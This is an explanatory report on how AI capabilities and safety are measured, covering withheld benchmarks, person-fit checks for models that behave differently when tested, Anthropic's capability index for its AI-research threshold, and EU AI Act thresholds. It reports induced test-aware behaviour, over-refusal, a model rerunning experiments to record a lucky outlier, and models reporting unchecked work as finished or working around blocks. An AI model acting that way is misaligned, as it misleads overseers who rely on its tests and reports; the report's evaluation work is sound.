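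The mixed model also separates variation between repeated answers to the same question from variation between questions. A group of AI models scored about 83% on average on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. In one task, models answer questions about small tables of data, and in the other, they judge whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent when repeating a table question than when repeating an argument question, but their success varied more from one table question to the next.

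Repeated attempts add little new information on the table task, so a tester should spend the budget on more questions. Repeated attempts are more useful on the logic task, where someone using the model could also reasonably ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree.

### Tests on data that developers haven't seen

Error margins do not account for contamination. If a model has memorised the answers, a larger benchmark makes the score more precise, but the score still does not measure the intended ability. One remedy is to keep the questions from developers.

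CAISI did this for part of its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an openly available Chinese model, in spring 2026. CAISI reports that DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on seven of CAISI's nine benchmarks.

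| Benchmark | What it tests | Access | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Public | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Public | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | Public | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | Public | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Translating software into another programming language | Withheld | 60% | 44% |
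| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | Withheld, but some outside parties may have seen it | 63% | 46% |

The two withheld benchmarks show the largest gaps, as expected if the public ones were contaminated. But other explanations also fit the table. The cybersecurity benchmark is public and shows almost as large a gap, and both models score close to the maximum on the mathematics benchmark, which leaves little room for a gap. DeepSeek could also have reported the benchmarks that suited its model best without training on any of them. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, to guard against the suspicion that it had chosen them selectively.

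Two months later, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored about 42%, well below Opus 4.6. CAISI had first reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up properly. This precaution matters because scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, a bigger difference than the gaps between most of the leading models on those benchmarks.

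CAISI combines its benchmarks into one score with the Rasch model, which it chose because it is simple and predicts well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that model too simple for their eight safety benchmarks, but one of their criteria, which heavily penalizes extra parameters, favored it on seven of them. CAISI had only 35 AI models to analyze, so the simpler choice is defensible.

A separate NIST programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), is meant to run tests on withheld data continuously. As NIST (2026) sets out in its road map of July 2026, outside organisations contribute unpublished datasets with a task for each, and developers submit models for NIST to run on them. NIST plans to publish every score with a measure of its uncertainty. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tasks, all of which use images:

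- reading measurements from quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons (641 trials)
- checking variants in the human genome (10,000 trials)
- recognising public safety events (3,000 trials)

With 10,000 independent trials, an error rate of 10% would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so random error would be a minor concern. But that margin applies only to that kind of genome data. NIST's *FAQs* warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, but says some generalization might become possible once the programme has many more datasets. Participation is voluntary, and the programme had results from only one model at its launch. It is too early to tell whether developers of the most capable models will take part.

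Outsiders can't look for mistakes in test items that are withheld. Sang Truong and colleagues could find wrong answer keys in published benchmarks only because they had the items. When a test is withheld, the public has to trust whoever runs it to check the items carefully and report the results. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman list the effect of publishing a benchmark on later testing as an open question.

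That trust is under some strain in the United States. In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), by November it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and was informally reporting to a White House office. Later that month, however, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what the person already knows. In October, CAISSI's partner Scale AI had presented a withheld set of 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly, so models can still improve on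 the test.

### Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

Secret questions don't help if a model recognises that it is taking a test and changes its behavior. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for signs of this in the pattern of answers. Their safety benchmarks measure how a model behaves, not how well it can reason, so a high θ means a strong tendency to give the response the benchmark rewards. The findings may therefore not carry over to tests of cognitive ability.

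The researchers estimated a separate θ for each model on each of the eight benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (refusing harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard (answering harmless requests that look harmful), in reverse |
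| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (truthful answers); Do-Not-Answer (refusing harmful requests) |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench (refusing harmful requests); Health-ORSC (harm that depends on the context) |

Models that refused more of HarmBench's harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness. An average of the eight scores therefore doesn't measure a single trait called "safety", and refusing more requests of every kind could raise several of a model's scores.

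The conclusion that there are several factors is better supported than the names given to them. Do-Not-Answer, for example, consists of harmful requests but is grouped under truthfulness. The researchers present the labels as summaries of the correlations, not as validated constructs. It is also unclear from their data whether there are two factors or three.

### Short adaptive tests

In the same study, adaptive tests of ten questions achieved a saving of 97 to 99%, but most of this came from asking ten questions instead of several hundred, and any ten questions would achieve it. Choosing the questions adaptively made the error 18 to 34% lower than with ten random questions on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard.

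The benefit shrinks as the test gets longer. With 25 items the error was 4 to 21% smaller, and with 50 items a random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive selection picks the items that give the most information about θ, which aren't necessarily typical of the benchmark, so a large random sample can predict the full score better. For the average of all eight benchmarks, the advantage of adaptive tests persisted at longer test lengths, and a random test needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

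The choice of which score to estimate mattered more than the choice of items. When the researchers reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging, so that strict refusal counted in the same direction throughout the suite, the correlation between model rankings from 25 random items and those from the full suite rose from 0.65 to 0.82. This gain was larger than any achieved by their item-selection methods.

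Adaptive tests also need calibrated items, which take a lot of resources to produce. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) reduces the resources needed by using a language model trained to predict a question's difficulty from its text. The paper also describes a generator trained to write questions of a requested difficulty.

Short tests are easy to repeat whenever a developer updates a model, which makes it easier to catch a change that a single test before release would miss. But a ten-item test that perfectly reproduces a benchmark also reproduces its faults. For example, a short version of HarmBench won't predict how safely a model behaves with real users if the full benchmark doesn't.

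### How person-fit works

Person-fit statistics flag answer patterns that are unlikely given the test-taker's estimated ability. Suppose two test-takers, A and B, answer five Rasch items and each get three right, so both have an estimated θ of 0.59.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of success at θ = 0.59 | 93% | 83% | 64% | 40% | 20% |
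| A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| B | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |

A's pattern has a probability of 0.93 × 0.83 × 0.64 × 0.60 × 0.80, or about 0.24. B failed the two easiest items and passed the two hardest, and the probability of that pattern is about 0.0006, some 400 times smaller. The statistic *l_z* puts such probabilities on a common scale:

l_z = (log-probability of the pattern − its expected value)/its standard deviation

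The expected value and standard deviation are those for a test-taker with the same θ. A's l_z is about 1.0 and B's is about −4.4. In human testing, a very low value can mean that the test-taker copied the hard answers or stopped paying attention, but the examiner can't tell which from the value alone.

### Catching models that act differently in a test

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether person-fit would expose a model that changes its behavior for a test. They induced this behavior on 196 items from HarmBench, using a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model) that announced an evaluation and told the model to be as cautious as possible. In some runs this instruction applied to every item. In others it applied only to the category of harm where the model was normally weakest, or only when a certain phrase appeared.

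The model refuses more often than it normally would, which raises its score and makes it look safer than it is. The researchers call this sandbagging, although the model isn't hiding a skill by giving wrong answers.

They flagged a run if its l_z was below −0.87. This cutoff would also flag 10% of the 171 ordinary models used for comparison.

| Where the model was more cautious | Runs that person-fit flagged |
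|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Only when the phrase appeared | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Person-fit flagged at least 80% of the selective runs under each of the prompt's three wordings. The lowest rate, 80%, was eight of ten runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. Runs with extra caution on every item were harder to flag because their response pattern is much the same as that of a model that is always that cautious.

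For those runs, the researchers needed an earlier result, so they gave the model 40 items and compared its θ with its previous value. Extra caution on every item had raised θ by a median of 1.69, enough to lift the chance of refusal from 50% to 84% on an item with a discrimination of 1. The comparison caught 84% of these runs. Together, the two checks caught 94 to 97% of the runs, whether or not the extra caution was selective.

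Comparing scores over time requires a trustworthy earlier score, which a new model may not have. Scores can also shift for legitimate reasons. If a developer trains a model to refuse more harmful requests, its θ should rise, and the comparison can't distinguish that improvement from the model behaving better only because it is being tested.

A person-fit flag alone is also weak evidence if selective sandbagging is rare. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 do it, and that an auditor flags 90% of those models and 10% of the honest ones. The auditor would then flag nine sandbagging models and 99 honest ones, so only about one flagged model in 12 would be a real case. A flag may be a good reason to retest a model, but not to accuse its developer of wrongdoing.

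A more basic difficulty is that the method treats the 171 comparison models' answers as genuine. If some of those models already behave differently when they recognise a test, their test answers have helped to set what the method counts as normal.

The experiment differs most from the real danger in that its models were following instructions. The prompt also told them about the evaluation, so the results don't show how often a model recognises a test unaided. A capable system that decides for itself when and how to change its answers is a harder challenge than a model instructed to be cautious. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that such a system might be harder to catch, and that they haven't tested the checks on a model trained to evade them. A normal person-fit value is therefore not proof that a highly capable model made an honest effort.

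Person-fit would also be hard to apply to such a model's cognitive abilities, because it compares the model's pattern of passes and failures with what is normal for the models used in calibration. A new model with an unusual mix of strengths could fail items that are easy for others and pass hard ones without any intent to deceive. And if it passes nearly everything, there are too few failures to form a pattern.

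### Whether the tested model is still the one in use

A score can also go out of date without notice. Most people use AI models through an online service, and the company running it may alter or replace the model without changing its name. To detect this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared a service's answers with stored answers from the advertised model. They collected new answers from 16 services on 500 items each and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models these services ran.

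One service's results on TruthfulQA differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of the items. The researchers expected only 2% to differ through ordinary variation, so they concluded that the service's behavior had changed. But 2% may be too strict a standard, because the automatic scoring of TruthfulQA is unstable. When the researchers repeated the test, the median service's results differed on 25% of the items. On Do-Not-Answer, which has a steadier scoring method, the median was 2.8%, so a 33.6% difference there would have been far more convincing evidence of a change.

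## A developer's safety threshold: Anthropic's use of a capability index

Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models under a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets thresholds for capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping people develop new biological weapons. Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Since April 2026, Anthropic has used a general capability index as evidence about whether its models have reached that threshold.

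### What it takes to cross the threshold

The danger is a feedback loop. AI models help researchers build better models, which help them even more, until progress is fast enough to threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop. A model crosses it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, within a factor of five.
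- It dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling the pace, and the likely reason is the automation of AI research.

The condition about pace is met only if AI causes the speed-up. If Anthropic's models improved twice as fast because the company had hired more people or bought more computers, the threshold would not be crossed. Using AI to double each researcher's output would not be enough either, because Anthropic expects extra research effort to bring diminishing returns. Doubling the pace of progress would therefore take a much larger increase in output.

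Crossing the threshold would not automatically block a release. Under the version of the policy adopted in February 2026, Anthropic has to state whether a model crosses the threshold and give an overall assessment of the risk. It can conclude that a model has crossed the threshold but that safeguards keep the risk low.

Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks to show that its models fell short of the threshold. Failing them was good evidence that a model lacked skills it would need to speed up research, but later models did too well for the tasks to serve this purpose. One task is to make a short piece of performance-critical code run faster. Anthropic rates a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had already passed most of the tests. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from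 automated R&D" section* that Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

### A bend in the trend

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, released with the model in April, introduced a different kind of evidence, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (the Anthropic ECI). It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks link the internal data to the public data, so the scores are not comparable with Epoch's. Outsiders can apply the method to public results but can't reproduce Anthropic's scores.

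The aim was to see whether Anthropic's own models had started to improve faster. The researchers kept only models that set a new high score, chose one of them as a breakpoint, and fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. Dividing the later slope by the earlier one gives the *slope ratio*. A ratio of 1 means that progress continued at the same pace. They tried three breakpoints, and the chart in the card gives these slopes for the two that produced the lowest and highest ratios:

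| Breakpoint | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slopes are nearly identical, so the difference comes from the later ones. The difference matters for the threshold because one ratio is above the doubling that Anthropic gives as its example and the other is below it. Whether the company's pace of progress had doubled therefore depends on which model is used as the breakpoint.

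A single jump in capability is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose that scores rise by s points a year, that one model lands J points above the trend, and that the later slope covers a window of w years ending with that model. The ratio is then

R = 1 + J/(s × w)

Nine days later, in its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the old trend. With s = 15, this gives a ratio of 3.3 for a window of two months, 2.0 for four and a half months and 1.4 for a year. The formula only roughly approximates a fitted line, but it shows why the later breakpoint gives a higher ratio. It also means that the slope ratio can't be used to tell a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration until more models are released.

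With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the only later model is Mythos Preview, which came out two months afterward. A one-point change in Mythos Preview's score would therefore shift the slope after the breakpoint by about 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. Anthropic later estimated that score at 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8.

The score is this uncertain because most of Anthropic's benchmarks lie below Mythos Preview's level. The published interval may still be too narrow. Anthropic calculated it by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, so any two selections share most of their benchmarks. A simple average would vary only half as much across these selections as across entirely new sets of benchmarks of the original size. If the fitted index behaves similarly, the interval describes Anthropic's collection of benchmarks much better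 than capability in general.

Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio held up. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to test whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The card first describes these checks as confirming that the ratio was relatively stable, but it concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. Anthropic was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview's lead larger or smaller. The evidence for a bend is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular size.

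### Why Anthropic did not attribute the bend to AI

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of its research.

The most direct evidence is that Anthropic traced the gains to specific advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the models available at the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic concedes that this is also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the research details are commercially sensitive. It gave some external reviewers more information, but everyone else has to rely on its account.

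Another reason is about timing, and anyone can check the logic. The rise up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so any AI contribution came from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect would appear only in its successors. This is correct, but it weakens the index as a safety measure as well as the case for alarm, because a flat trend would have shown just as little about how much Mythos Preview would help Anthropic's researchers.

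Anthropic also cited a survey that asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. Testing promising ideas still takes computing power, so Anthropic estimated that the overall effect on progress was below a factor of 2. It estimated that reaching 2 would take productivity gains roughly ten times as large as those reported.

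That estimate depends on how strongly progress responds to productivity, a number the card doesn't give. If the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to a power e, and doubling the pace takes a 40-fold gain, then e = log 2/log 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds progress up by a factor of only 1.3. With e = 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the pace and meet the condition. Without knowing how Anthropic arrived at its value, outsiders can't judge whether it is nearer the truth than 0.5.

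Finally, early claims about the model's achievements were overstated. During the first weeks of internal use, staff reported several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real but smaller contribution, sometimes that the model had reliably carried out an approach specified by a person. Anthropic acknowledges that it looked only into positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported. Outsiders also can't examine these cases.

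The card calls the four reasons independent, but three of them rely on what Anthropic's employees say about their own work. If staff tend to underestimate how much the models helped them, the interviews, the survey and the follow-ups could all be wrong in the same direction. Only the argument about timing doesn't rely on these accounts, and it doesn't establish what caused the bend.

### The role of staff judgment

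The main reason Anthropic gave for its final determination, ahead of the index and the four reasons, was that its staff had used Mythos Preview extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. According to the card, this was a qualitative judgment by the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination, based on talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

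The card illustrates the judgment with mistakes that a competent researcher would be unlikely to make. After one optimisation job, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result. That is a serious flaw in a researcher, but Anthropic selected the examples, so they don't show how often the model fails.

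A survey of 18 employees provides slightly more evidence. One thought the model could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so. Even if the answers are accurate, they don't come close to showing that the model could replace the entire research staff. The respondents were also assessing their own employer's product.

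One reason to accept this kind of evidence is that people who work with a model every day see how it handles vague instructions and week-long projects, which benchmarks mostly leave out. But nobody else can repeat their observations, and Anthropic admits that it is hard to explain the basis for its judgment to outsiders when the model does so well on every task that is easy to score.

### Later models

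If Mythos Preview had started a faster trend, the models after it should have moved further and further above the old trend line. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both on the old line, and Anthropic (2026) concluded in May that Opus 4.8, like Opus 4.7, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Both Opus models are weaker than Mythos Preview, though, so they were not much of a test of whether the trend had sped up.

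Claude Mythos 5 was a better test of whether progress was accelerating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published in June, gives it a score of 161.3, 2.4 points above Mythos Preview two months earlier. The expected gain was 2.6 points at the old pace of about 15 points a year, and 5.2 at double that pace. Anthropic took the result as inconsistent with compounding acceleration. The estimate is closer to the old pace, but the interval around the score runs from 157.3 to 165.4, so a gain of five points was well within the error.

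In July, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1. It was the first Opus model to score above the old trend, by about as much as the Mythos models. Anthropic saw no further change of slope but called this "not conclusive". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 went further and described the jump at Mythos Preview as a one-time event that raised the trend line without making it steeper.

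These conclusions rest on scores that change from card to card, because Anthropic adds benchmarks and refits the whole index each time.

| Scores as published in | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 158.9 | 161.3 | – | – |
| July | – | 161.3 | 162.1 | – |
| September | – | 159.5 | 160.7 | 162.0 |

On the September fit, Mythos 5.1 scores 1.3 points higher than Opus 5, although the headline numbers, which come from different fits, put it slightly lower. The September refit also lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points, which is more than a month of progress at the old pace. Anthropic points out that such shifts are well within its error bars. But they are also nearly as large as the differences it uses to decide whether progress is accelerating, so only scores from the same fit are worth comparing.

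Anthropic has not consistently applied its rule for which models count toward the slope ratio, which is supposed to include every model that advances the frontier. It included Mythos 5, although that model's interval overlapped heavily with Mythos Preview's. It left out Opus 5, which had the highest score so far, and described it as statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. Including Opus 5 would probably not have changed the conclusion, since its score was less than a point higher, but a measure meant to detect acceleration needs a fixed rule about which models count.

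The other evidence changed more than the index did. For Mythos 5, Anthropic sampled 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version and had Claude look for mistakes in them. In 41 cases the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't, and in 9 it had worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case it reported that a new software release was healthy after checking for a single type of error, while 77,000 errors of another type piled up. These counts are a clear improvement on hand-picked examples because they show roughly how common each problem is.

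By September, Anthropic had stopped running the old research tasks and was using a test called CoBench. The model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a system able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

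CoBench tests the threshold more directly than a general index does, and the two rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 has the highest index score but did slightly worse than Opus 5 on CoBench. On an earlier run, Mythos 5 did somewhat worse than Mythos Preview, despite its higher index score. Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5.1's result partly reflects its tendency to run shorter investigations, and Anthropic's staff found the model somewhat more useful than Opus 5. The different rankings at least show that a gap of a few index points is a poor guide to how much a model helps with Anthropic's own research.

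Anthropic judged that none of these models crossed the threshold. But it was less sure in August than in earlier risk reports, partly because the concrete tasks had run out and partly because it saw early signs of possible acceleration.

### Outside readings

METR tested several of the models before release and broadly supported Anthropic's conclusions. It tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its ability with those tasks. According to the findings Anthropic published, METR thought the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend. It thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the company.

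METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic also published, drew on the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Anthropic's public models. METR considered this consistent with above-trend growth in skills relevant to AI research. But the model was still below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR tentatively thought that much of AI research depends on that kind of judgment, because feedback in research is often scarcer and more expensive than in a benchmark.

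METR also suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated their productivity gain from Mythos Preview when they put it at fourfold. If so, Anthropic's conclusion that the pace had not doubled is more likely to be correct than its survey results suggest.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions the index itself. The August report describes an internal model, "Model 2", that Anthropic does not plan to release. It scores only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the index, about a month of progress, but on the test of replacing Anthropic's researchers it scored far above Mythos Preview's 54.8%. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates the model because Anthropic built it for internal work and did not train it in a wide range of general skills. This is speculation, but the scores are what one would expect from a model that specializes in research. The threshold is meant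 to catch such a model, and a general index could easily miss it.

Two models with similar index scores can still differ greatly in a particular domain. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5* describes Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 as a few index points, 158.3 against 155.5, but the gap in cybersecurity as vast. Anthropic calculated the score for Opus 4.8 from only 11 benchmarks.

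### What the index contributed

The index was most useful for prompting Anthropic to investigate why Mythos Preview was above the trend. Anthropic then published at least an outline of its answer. Without the index, the April card would have had little besides saturated tests and staff opinions. By publishing later scores, Anthropic also gave outsiders some evidence that the jump was not the start of a steeper trend.

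Anthropic introduced the index to rule out acceleration, reasoning that if overall progress has not sped up, AI can't have doubled it. In April the index failed to rule acceleration out, and the decision depended instead on the interviews and the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment. When later scores stayed close to the shifted trend, Anthropic counted them as evidence that the threshold had not been crossed. This is consistent with how a test for ruling something out should work, but the test has to be sensitive enough to detect a doubling.

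The index would be slow to show an acceleration. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points in either direction, so the difference between two models has a margin of nearly 6 if their errors are independent. A doubled pace adds 15 points a year, so the extra progress would take between four and five months to exceed that margin, and longer if the published intervals are too narrow. Anthropic acknowledges that its indicators lag and would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration. In a feedback loop, models would be contributing more and more to their successors during the months before detection.

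Anthropic could make the index more informative by committing in advance to a minimum window, a fixed set of benchmarks and a slope ratio that would trigger an outside investigation. The ratio still could not show whether AI was the cause, but Anthropic would find it harder to dismiss a disappointing result.

The index also helps determine how closely Anthropic examines a new model. Anthropic did not assess Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 against the threshold from scratch, because both were less capable overall than Mythos Preview, which it had already cleared. This shortcut saves effort and is usually reasonable, but it would be a mistake for a model like Model 2, whose research ability is well ahead of its general score.

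Anthropic's most consequential decision about Mythos Preview was to withhold it from general release and give it to a small group of partners for defensive work. It did so mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. This threshold played no part in the decision, and Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic's evidence came from watching the model break into real software, because the model had already solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a standard cybersecurity benchmark.

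## The European Union's AI Act: classifying models by capability

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for every developer that offers models in the EU, whereas Anthropic wrote its own threshold and decides for itself whether a model has crossed it. Two of the Act's categories depend on what a model can do. Developers of *general-purpose* models have to document them and respect copyright. If a general-purpose model has *systemic risk*, its developer must also test it for large-scale dangers and reduce those dangers. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

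### Where the law depends on capability

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It gives no number for either. One of its recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters qualifies if its developer trained it on a large amount of data. The Commission's guidelines use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, and set the threshold at 10²³. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, developers of compressed or distilled versions must also count the compute that went into the original model.

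The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood in July 2026, sets out two ways for a general-purpose model to be classified as having systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, but can argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception.

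When the Commission designates a model itself, it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute, kinds of input and output, benchmark results and reach in the EU market (Prighter, *Annex XIII*). Under Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a developer can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation.

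Under Article 51, a model "shall be classified" as having systemic risk if it meets *any* of the listed conditions, one of which is having high-impact capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that these capabilities aren't enough on their own, because the Act defines systemic risk separately and a highly capable model with near-perfect safeguards might pose none. This is a sensible policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the article's wording.

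The Commission can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which amend details without a new vote on the whole law. Article 51 requires it to do so when the thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, despite calls from experts and EU governments. The July text still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, and the Commission does not appear to have replaced it by December 2026.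 Compute remains the only numerical trigger, although the law defines systemic risk largely by capability.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six studies in October 2025 to help put these rules into practice. Three of them propose ways to measure what a model can do. External experts wrote these three, and each carries a notice that it does not represent the Commission's position. They are advisory, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted any of their methods.

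### Generality from ADeLe scores

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose using ADeLe, whose ability scores mark the demand level at which a model succeeds half the time. They chose four domains from a list of 14:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

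The tester first specifies the model and any tools it may use, and excludes models that can't follow instructions for varied tasks. The tester then assesses each remaining model in every domain, using whichever medium, such as text or audio, suits the model best. Finally, the tester either averages the results or counts the domains in which the model reaches a minimum level.

Burden and colleagues illustrate this with the 15 models from the original ADeLe study. The table shows some of the averages and whether each model would count as general-purpose at three possible thresholds.

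| Model | Average ability | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | yes | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | yes | yes | no |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | yes | no | no |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | yes | no | no |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | no | no | no |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.61 | no | no | no |
| **All 15 models** | | **8 pass** | **4 pass** | **1 passes** |

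The choice of threshold matters far more than the kind of average. GPT-4o scores 3.90 with the ordinary average and 3.84 with the harmonic mean, which penalises weak domains most. Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to the authorities, but describe 4.0 as matching what users and experts would intuitively call general-purpose. They name GPT-4o as an example, although it falls just short of 4.0 in their own table. They also suggest requiring a pass in three of the four domains, so that one weak domain doesn't disqualify a model.

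A threshold of 4.0 would be much too high for this law. Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the amount at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. At 4.0 it wouldn't even count as general-purpose, so neither set of duties would apply to it. GPT-3.5 Turbo would also fall below the threshold, although people used it for a very wide range of tasks. Llama-3.2-1B seems to qualify under the recital because it has slightly more than a billion parameters, but only a threshold of about 1.6 or lower would include it.

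The researchers also recommend calibrating the levels against human success rates, but didn't do so. They propose testing a few hundred items per domain on people recruited online, then extrapolating to the higher levels. Without this step, the same threshold may be much stricter in one domain than in another, as Romero and colleagues' estimates suggest.

### High-impact capabilities from benchmark scores

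For the systemic-risk category, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) uses principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The paper interprets this combination as general capability, similar to the general factors described earlier.

In their example, they ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (academic questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems). They standardised each benchmark, so that a score counts by how far it is from the average of the 33 models, and calculated the weights. With scores from 0 to 1, the result is

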